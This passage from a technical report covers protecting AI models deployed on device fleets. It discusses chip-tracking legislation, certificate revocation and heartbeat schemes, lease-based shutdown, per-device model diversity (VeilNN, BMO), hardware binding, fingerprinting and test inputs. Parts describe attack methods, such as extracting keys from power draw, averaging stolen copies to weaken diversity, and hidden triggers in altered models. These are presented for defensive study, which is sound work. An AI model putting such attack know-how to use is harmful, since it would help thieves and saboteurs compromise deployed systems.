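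The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor, Nvidia's representatives said in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when reporters asked for confirmation. But Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later, which suggests that it considers at least a rough check practical.

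On 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law but hadn't passed. The day before, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott had endorsed it and two other chip bills (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the three bills needed to be added to the annual defence bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026), which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

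The act would do little for the owner of a model on a hospital's server, because it is meant to reveal whether a chip has gone to the wrong country, and a dishonest administrator can attack the server without moving it. It may not help with stolen cameras either. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, by the American think tank CSIS, describes a draft that excluded consumer hardware and edge devices.

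### Three ways to withdraw trust

Once an operator decides a road unit is lost, everyone has to stop trusting it. The authority can publish a revocation list, let the unit's certificates expire, or order the unit to disable itself.

| Method | How trust ends | What happens if an attacker blocks the messages | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Receivers check each certificate against a list | Receivers without the new list keep trusting the unit | No fixed limit |
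| Short-lived certificates | The authority refuses to issue the next one | The unit can't collect new certificates | Until the last stored certificate expires |
| Deletion by the unit | A protected chip in the unit obeys a signed order | The order never arrives | No fixed limit, unless silence also ends trust |

A new revocation list can take weeks to reach an RSU. AASHTO, ITE and NEMA's draft requires an RSU to refresh its list only once every two weeks. Suppose a thief takes the on-board unit (OBU) from a bus that can request green lights, and the authority publishes a list that includes it the same day. An RSU that fetched its list an hour earlier may keep granting the requests for about two weeks. If the authority publishes only once a month, the minimum frequency in 5GAA's draft policy, the wait could reach 30 + 14 = 44 days. An agency can demand a faster schedule, but an RSU with no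 connection still won't get the new list.

Revocation lists also grow as the authority adds certificates. The American system reduces this growth by listing a single value that covers all of a car's certificates. But cars then take longer to check each message, as Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues point out in *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (2024).

Letting certificates expire avoids the need for a revocation list, and it suits RSUs better than cars. If Maricopa County's 750 RSUs each collected a certificate every hour instead of every week, the authority would issue 126,000 a week, or about one every five seconds. Millions of cars that change certificates every few minutes would need far more, and Scopelliti and colleagues consider it infeasible for a central authority to reissue them that often. But an RSU with hourly certificates would be unable to send validly signed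 messages after an hour without a connection.

The third method relies on the lost unit to delete its own keys. In REWIRE, a design proposed in 2015, the authority broadcasts an order naming a certificate, and a protected chip in the car responds by deleting its keys. But whoever controls the rest of the car can discard the order before it reaches the chip. The designers suggested adding regular keep-alive messages and having the chip delete its keys if they stopped, but an attacker could still let those messages through and block only the orders.

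### Making silence end the trust

Scopelliti and colleagues close that gap by combining the order and the keep-alive in one message, which they call a heartbeat. Each heartbeat contains the time, a list of certificates to revoke, and the authority's signature. The protected chip has no clock it can trust, so it takes the time from the latest heartbeat and stamps it on every message it signs. Other cars reject a message if its stamp is older than a set limit, Tv.

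If an attacker passes on a heartbeat that lists the car's certificate, the chip stops signing. If the attacker blocks the heartbeats, the chip's time stops advancing, and other cars soon reject its messages as out of date. The attacker can't get around this by blocking heartbeats until the authority drops the certificate from the list and then letting a newer one through, because the chip also stops signing when it receives a message stamped more than Tv ahead of its own time.

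Suppose Tv is 30 seconds and the authority revokes a car at noon. With the heartbeats blocked, the car's chip can't stamp a message later than 12:00:00. Another car accepts that stamp until its own time passes 12:00:30. Since that car may itself be up to 30 seconds behind the authority, it might accept a last message at 12:01:00. In general,

longest time to revocation = 2 × Tv

The researchers used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to prove the first half of this for any value of Tv: no car accepts a message from a revoked car once the receiving car's own time is more than Tv past the revocation. The other half rests on the assumption that honest cars are never more than Tv behind the authority.

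The scheme also assumes that the authority is honest and that the attacker can't break into the chip or read its keys from emissions. The attacker may control everything else in the car, including its network connection. The scheme is therefore strong against altered software but much weaker against device capture. Someone who has extracted the keys can stamp messages with any time they like, and the authority would have to use a conventional revocation list or wait for the certificates to expire.

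To test the design, Scopelliti and colleagues simulated 400 vehicles for two hours on a computer cluster. A tenth of the vehicles were malicious, and the network lost 40% of the heartbeats and delayed another 40%. With a 30-second window, the upper limit on revocation time was 60 seconds. When vehicles passed on every heartbeat they received, the median revocation time was 17 seconds. When malicious vehicles discarded the heartbeats that named them, the median rose to 32 seconds, and 99% of revocations took no more than 40. If the other vehicles also checked senders against the list in the heartbeat, the median fell to 20 seconds. Encrypting the heartbeats also helped, because attackers could no longer tell which ones to discard.

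These figures cover only cases in which someone accepted a message after the revocation. Despite severe network losses, no honest vehicle permanently lost synchronisation. The lists stayed short because a certificate can be removed after Tv. In a separate calculation with 800 certificates, a fifth of them belonging to attackers, the list had fewer than 17 entries 99.99% of the time.

The main drawback is vulnerability to jamming. An uncompromised car that misses heartbeats for longer than Tv will disable itself when it receives the next fresh message, and the authority then has to restore it. Scopelliti and colleagues argue that this adds little harm, because a jammed car is cut off under any scheme. This seems to understate the harm. A car with ordinary stored certificates can resume as soon as the jamming stops, whereas a car with a 30-second window might need to enrol again after a minute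 beside a jammer. A 15-minute window would make this rarer and would suit rural roads with patchy coverage, but revocation could then take half an hour.

### Putting numbers on a model's lease

A model's lease also ends when renewals stop, so the owner can shut down a stolen machine without reaching it. If a lease lasts L hours and the machine renews it every R hours, then

longest run after the last renewal = L
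outage an honest machine is sure to survive = L − R

With a 24-hour lease renewed every 6 hours, a stolen machine can run for up to 24 hours after its last renewal. A machine that hasn't been stolen may lose its connection just before a renewal is due, when the lease has 18 hours left, so it is only sure to keep running through outages of up to 18 hours.

| Lease | Renewed every | Longest run after the last renewal | Outage an honest machine is sure to survive |
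|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 45 minutes |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |
| 35 days | 30 days | 35 days | 5 days |

A thief who keeps the machine online can keep renewing its lease until the owner finds out. Suppose someone steals a server with a 24-hour lease at 6 p.m. on Friday, and the owner notices at 6 a.m. on Monday. If the server renewed its lease just before then, it could run until 6 a.m. on Tuesday, 84 hours after the theft. Prompt reporting may therefore reduce the thief's time with a working server more than a shorter lease would.

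A shorter lease gives a thief less time to use a stolen camera, but it also makes it easier for a saboteur to stop a camera by jamming its connection. A jammer in a lorry parked overnight for ten hours would stop a camera with a one-hour lease within the first hour, but wouldn't stop one with a 24-hour lease. Renewing the lease more often avoids this trade-off, because it protects cameras still under their owner's control without giving a thief more time. If a 24-hour lease is renewed every hour, the time a camera is guaranteed to keep running after losing contact rises from 18 hours to 23. For 100,000 cameras, the owner's key service would have to handle about 28 renewals a second instead of five.

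That service becomes a weak point, because an attacker who could keep it offline for a day would do more damage than any roadside jammer. If the cameras' renewals were evenly spread over each six-hour period, the first cameras would stop 18 hours after the service failed, half would have stopped after 21 hours and all of them after 24.

None of these leases can get back weights that have already been copied. They do limit how long an attacker has access to readable weights on a machine, provided the program erases the weights from memory when the lease ends. An hour may still be enough for an administrator who already knows how to copy them.

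### Clocks that the customer controls

Stopping the clock in a connected car achieves little, because other cars reject its old messages. No other devices do this for a camera that counts lorries, so if an attacker can stop the clock that its lease depends on, a 24-hour lease never ends.

The operating system's clock is no use for this, since an administrator can change it. Scopelliti and colleagues wrote in 2024 that trusted execution environments (TEEs) couldn't rely on a trusted source of time either. Some newer server processors give a confidential virtual machine a protected count of elapsed time, which the host can't turn back. This count covers a machine that stays on. To cover a machine that someone has switched off, the program can keep the decryption key only in protected memory, so that the machine has to request the key from the owner again after a restart.

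A simpler device could count work instead of hours. A camera that processes ten pictures a second processes 864,000 in a day, so the owner could grant permission for that many pictures instead of for a day. An attacker who stopped the clock would gain nothing. The count has to survive a restart, or the attacker could reset it by unplugging the camera. It should therefore be kept in a security module with a counter that can only go up.

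Some customers, such as a defence ministry or a power station, may keep their servers on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection. The server can still produce a fresh challenge and a signed report, which an employee carries out on a memory stick and sends to the owner. The employee later carries the signed renewal back in. Few customers would put up with this every day. If they did it every 30 days, the 35-day lease would leave five days for delays such as illness, holidays or a lost memory stick, but a thief could run the server for more than a month.

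Location signals can't reach the owner from such a site either, so someone has to go and look. This is one reason the Chip Security Act includes an inspection option. Rehman's objection to predictable visits is especially strong here, because the customer controls access to the site and the owner gets no other evidence between visits.

### Should a cut-off device stop?

In the United States, Foster's original plan would have required rules for tracking chips and preventing unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported in 2025. The draft that CSIS describes avoided mandatory "kill switches" and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. Under that draft, a chip in the wrong place would alert the authorities and keep working. Keeping it running makes sense when a mistaken shutdown could halt a hospital's computers, but it gives a smuggler more time.

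Whether a deployed model should keep running when it is cut off depends on what it does. If a camera that counts lorries stops, the city loses some traffic data. A heart monitor should keep raising alarms, even though the model's owner may have to accept a greater risk of theft. The owner sets the length of the lease, but the patient suffers if it runs out when the monitor is needed. A hospital would therefore benefit from a contract that states how long the licensed model will run without a connection and what happens if the owner's own service fails.

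A restart can help distinguish theft from an outage. A thief normally has to unplug a camera to take it, while a camera that has merely lost its network usually still has power. The owner could let a running device continue offline for a week but require fresh permission after any restart. A stolen camera would then fail to start, while a jammed one would keep working. The rule fails when a storm cuts the power and the network together, because a device that hasn't been stolen would restart and be unable to get permission. A device that people depend on in an emergency would therefore need a backup battery or a simpler model that can start without permission. The rule also doesn't stop an administrator from attacking a server while it is running.

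## How can the loss of one unit be kept from harming the rest?

The operator of a large fleet should expect to lose a unit sooner or later, so no unit should hold a secret that the others depend on. Suppose a city has 1,000 roadside units (RSUs), and each has an independent 0.1% chance of capture in a year. On average the city loses one a year, and the chance that it loses at least one is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63

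If each RSU has its own keys, an attacker who captures one gets only that unit's credentials. If all 1,000 units share a key, the city has a 63% chance of losing the whole fleet's key within a year and a 99% chance within five years. To cut the yearly chance to 1% by physical protection alone, the city would have to make each unit about a hundred times harder to capture, which would cost much more than giving each unit its own keys.

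Captures are rarely independent. Thieves in Winona, for example, took eight cameras. If thieves always took eight units at a time, an average loss of one unit a year would mean one theft about every eight years, or about a 12% chance of a theft in any year. That lower chance helps a city whose units share a key, but each theft would give the attacker eight units to compare, which matters for some of the AI defences below. If the device is sold publicly, an attacker can buy one, so the owner should treat capture as certain.

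A company whose cameras all run one model has the same problem as the city with the shared key. It can give each camera its own decryption key, but every key decrypts a copy of the same weights.

### How road systems contain a loss

Besides giving each unit its own keys, road systems limit what those keys can do. CAMP's *Security Credential Management System Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2016), a specification from a research consortium of carmakers, ties each certificate to numbered applications and to particular permissions within them. Someone who steals an RSU certified only for work-zone alerts can't use it to sign traffic-signal timing messages that cars will accept. Planners of the New York pilot assumed the traffic centre would sign traveller information itself, in which case a stolen RSU wouldn't hold that key.

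The receiving device has to enforce these limits. In examples from ISO/TC 204, a roadside unit drops a message from an application it doesn't recognise, and refuses a green light to a vehicle whose certificate lacks the right permission. The authorities are limited too, and one that issues enrolment credentials can't issue the certificates used to sign broadcasts, according to the *C-ITS ECA Overview* from Keyfactor, a certificate software company.

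Narrow permissions make changes slower. To use one of the application numbers that CAMP had reserved, a pilot project needed approval from CAMP and from a committee that met once a month.

A captured on-board unit (OBU) is harder to contain than a captured RSU because a car needs several valid certificates at once to protect its driver's privacy, whereas an RSU has no journeys to hide. Brecht and colleagues recommend at least 20 certificates a week, enough for one captured OBU to pose as 20 cars. They considered giving each certificate its own five-minute slot, which would prevent this, but a car would then have to store more than 300,000 certificates to cover three years.

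### Reports from other road users

If an attacker uses a captured unit to send false messages, nearby vehicles may notice. In an example from Brecht and colleagues, a car broadcasts a position three metres to one side of its real one. Oncoming cars warn their drivers of collisions that don't happen, store the suspicious messages and send them, encrypted, to a misbehaviour authority. To find out whether two certificates belong to the same car, the authority has to ask two other organisations, which should limit how many such requests they answer and record each one. If the authority confirms the misbehaviour, it revokes the car's credentials.

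ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2023) sets out a similar reporting service for Europe. A reporting standard doesn't establish how to detect false messages, however, and Brecht and colleagues left the detection methods to other projects. Reports can also be false. Each one contains the reporter's own certificate, so an attacker with 20 certificates might file 20 reports about an honest car that appear independent. In the American design, a revoked car can return only after someone wipes it and sets it up again. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) therefore recommends matching the response to the severity of the misbehaviour, with software updates among the options.

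Reporting works against copied keys because an attacker has to broadcast with a key to do much harm, and the broadcast leaves evidence. However, an attacker can run a copied model in private without leaving any evidence.

### Who can sign an update

A captured unit would be far more dangerous if the attacker could use it to send software to the others. ISO/TC 204's guidance avoids this by having each device store only the public key for checking new software. The manufacturer keeps the private key, so an attacker who reads everything in one roadside unit still can't sign an update for another.

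Philips smart light bulbs show how an attack on one unit can harm the rest when they share a key. In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2016), Ronen, Shamir and colleagues used equipment costing a few hundred dollars to measure a bulb's power draw and recover a secret key that Philips used to authenticate software for every bulb of that type. They could then install their own software on other people's bulbs by radio.

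Oesch and colleagues want the same rule for AI devices, so that no device in the field can sign a release for the fleet. A company can adopt this rule, along with separate credentials and narrow permissions, almost unchanged. A roadside camera might have permission to upload its own traffic counts and fetch its own model, but not to request pictures from other cameras. Even with these measures, someone who has copied the model from one camera can still use it to fool the others.

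### Giving each device a different model

If cameras ran different models, an image that fooled one might not fool the next. But the models have to behave differently, and different weights don't guarantee that. In the small model from the start of this report, h = ReLU(Wx + b) and z = Vh + c, the owner could double the weights in W that produce one of the numbers in h, double its entry in b, and halve the weights in V that use it. These changes cancel out, so two cameras could have different weights but give the same answer to every picture and be fooled by the same image.

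Oesch and colleagues suggest changes of this kind for another purpose, to hinder attackers who measure a device's emissions. The device could rearrange its weights every time it starts, so that attackers couldn't simply average thousands of readings.

Training a separate model for each camera changes how the models behave, but it is expensive and helps less than one might expect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* that between 56% and 70% of deceptive images made for one model still fooled a retrained one, depending on how much the attacker changed the picture. Training a model to resist deceptive images didn't help once the attacker had a copy of the model.

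Two cheaper methods, VeilNN and BMO, come from overlapping teams that published both in October 2026. Each makes many versions of one trained model.

VeilNN, the method in the paper just mentioned, adds calculations that cancel each other out and splits or merges layers, which makes the original structure hard to recover. It also alters the weights slightly, changing which images fool the model.

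Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your Boundaries*, describe BMO, which treats each row of weights as an arrow with a length and a direction:

row = length × direction

For example, the row (3, 4) has length 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8). BMO adds random noise to the largest numbers in the direction, restores the length and stores the result, which might be (3.25, 3.80). Each device gets different noise. The idea is that the lengths matter most for ordinary pictures, while the directions shape the boundary between one answer and another, where deceptive images work. Adding noise to the lengths instead gave much less protection. BMO needs no retraining, only one quick calculation for each copy.

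| | VeilNN | BMO |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that failed on other devices, at the recommended strength | 49% on average | 61% on average |
| What counted as a successful attack | Any wrong answer | The particular wrong answer the attacker wanted |
| Accuracy lost on ordinary pictures | 3.3 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| Attacks that failed when the attacker had the original model | 20% | At most 46%, at full strength |

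The two results are not directly comparable, because forcing a particular wrong answer is harder than causing any mistake. An attacker who only wants a camera to miss a lorry might succeed against BMO more often than the table suggests. The BMO paper's abstract gives a higher overall figure of 69%, against 22% for the best rival. Protection also varied by model type. At full strength, 11% of attacks still worked on convolutional networks, the traditional design for images, but 34% worked on the newer vision transformers.

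With VeilNN at the upper end of its recommended strength, about 46% of attacks carried over from one device to another. In a fleet of 1,000 cameras, an image that fools one camera would then fool about 460 of the others on average, instead of all of them. But an attacker can try again. If each new image had an independent 46% chance, at least one of three would fool a given camera about 84% of the time.

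An attacker who steals several cameras may do better still by averaging their weights. BMO's noise is independent for each device, so averaging eight copies would cut it to roughly 1/√8, or 35%, of its original size. The result would be closer to the original model, which is much more useful for making deceptive images. The BMO paper represents an attacker with many copies by giving that attacker the original model. VeilNN's changes to the model's structure should make copies harder to average. Oesch and colleagues expect the benefit of diversity to shrink with each captured device, and want researchers to report results by the number captured. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a realistic fleet.

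Both teams used standard sets of digital images, such as handwritten digits and everyday objects. A deceptive sticker on a real lorry has to work from various angles and in varying weather, so the figures for roadside cameras could be quite different.

Diversity also has drawbacks after the models are deployed. A 3.3-percentage-point loss of accuracy means about 330 more mistakes in every 10,000 pictures. The owner has to pay to test and update many versions, and an app company that now sends everyone the same file would have to prepare one for each user. Diversity also doesn't keep the model secret, because a thief who wants to count lorries can use any of the versions.

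### Binding a model to one device

A hardware-bound model is meant to work only on a device that holds a particular secret key. The key might determine which intermediate results the chip changes from positive to negative. On a chip without the key, the same weights would produce nonsense. This limits the damage if a thief copies only the stored file.

One such design, HPNN, dates from 2020. In 2024 other researchers recovered information about a locked model's key without reading it from the chip, using the model's structure, its locked weights and the scores it returned for their queries. Even a security module that protected the key perfectly might not have prevented this.

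Oesch and colleagues want designers to consider separately whether an attacker can copy the locked file, recover usable weights, or keep querying a captured device. A lock may stop only the copying. If the attacker recovers usable weights, the lock no longer protects the other cameras, because they all compute the same thing.

Each device also needs its own key. If devices shared a key, the whole fleet would again depend on its weakest unit. Separate keys make repairs harder, because a technician can't move a storage card from a broken camera to a spare. The owner has to prepare a new locked copy instead. Oesch and colleagues list as an open question how binding affects a fleet when several devices have been captured.

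### Tracing a leaked copy

A watermark is a hidden mark that lets an owner prove where a model came from. In 2017 Uchida and colleagues put such marks in a model's weights. A year later, Adi and colleagues trained a model to give distinctive answers to secret inputs, which lets an owner test a suspected copy over a network without seeing its weights.

A watermark shared by the whole fleet shows only which company made the model. To find out which device a leaked copy came from, the owner has to give each copy its own identifier, called a fingerprint. A fingerprint made of ten marks, each either present or absent, can distinguish 2^10 = 1,024 cameras.

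That number holds only if the thief leaves the marks alone. Someone with two copies can look for the marks where the copies differ, then remove some or mix them to point to an innocent customer. Further training, or training a new model to imitate the stolen one, may also remove them. Oesch and colleagues say fingerprints have to survive all this without implicating innocent devices, but don't give measured success rates for a fleet.

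A fingerprint is probably most useful on a customer-owned server. If a hospital's copy appears on the internet, the model's owner knows whom to question and can stop sending updates. For a camera on a pole, the fingerprint would identify the unit that someone opened, but perhaps not the person. If a thief only runs the model in private, the owner may never get a copy to examine.

### What test inputs can find

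Sending devices pictures with known answers is an easy way to check for altered models, subject to the limits described earlier. The check is weaker after a theft, because someone with a copy of the model can work out the correct answers in advance and program an altered camera to return them.

A small number of tests can also miss a rare fault. If an altered model gives wrong answers to one picture in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is

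0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.90

If a fault came with an official update, every camera has it, so the fleet can share the testing. If 1,000 cameras each test 1,000 different pictures, together they test a million and would almost certainly find the fault. Sharing the tests wouldn't help with one camera that somebody altered on its pole. It might also fail if the fault depends on a deliberately chosen trigger, such as an unusual sticker, that appears in none of the pictures.

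Oesch and colleagues consider test inputs most important for detecting hidden behaviour in an official release. The owner has signed the model, so checks on its origin will pass.

### Keeping the best model out of reach

The surest way to keep a thief from copying a valuable model from a camera is to store the model elsewhere. A company could install a smaller model in each camera and keep a better one in a data centre for pictures the small model can't classify. Each camera would then need a reliable connection, and a jammed camera would have only its small model. Some pictures would also have to leave the camera, and Tsiatsikas and colleagues note that rules on sensitive data often limit such transfers in healthcare and finance.

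The VeilNN and BMO results give another reason to keep the original model off exposed devices, even if its secrecy has no commercial value. When attackers had the original, 80% of their attacks worked on devices protected by VeilNN, compared with 46% when they had only another device's version. The owner therefore has to guard the original on its own computers, because a single leak would weaken the protection of every camera.

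Someone who captures a camera can also use its version of the model to attack the original in the data centre. In the VeilNN tests, 42% of attacks made with one device's version also fooled the original. A company that uses the original to check its cameras' answers therefore shouldn't treat agreement between the two as independent confirmation.

If the company used a freely available model in its cameras instead, attackers could study it without stealing anything. Such a model is better suited to counting lorries for a city's statistics than to issuing fines.

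### Which combinations researchers have tested

A fleet would probably need several of these defences at once, but most of the evidence concerns one at a time.

| Combination | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Altered weights and altered structure, as in VeilNN | Tested on image models |
| BMO on models stored with 16-bit weights | Tested; at the recommended strength, the share of attacks that failed was 3 to 6 percentage points lower |
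| Models trained to have different weaknesses, one per device | Tested as a group that answers together, but apparently not with one model per device |
| A trusted execution environment (TEE) for keys and updates, with a programmable chip running the model | Proposed by Oesch and colleagues |
| The same pair of chips, with weights that the device rearranges as it runs | Proposed by Oesch and colleagues |
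| A different model and a separate fingerprint on each device | No published fleet test apparent |

Some defences interfere with each other. For example, a device that keeps rearranging its weights would no longer match the approved value that attestation normally relies on. The verifier would have to approve both the original model and the program that rearranges it, and still detect a substitute. Checking devices with test inputs is also harder when they run different models, because a working camera may give a slightly different answer from its neighbour. The owner would need to record the expected answers for each version before sending it out.
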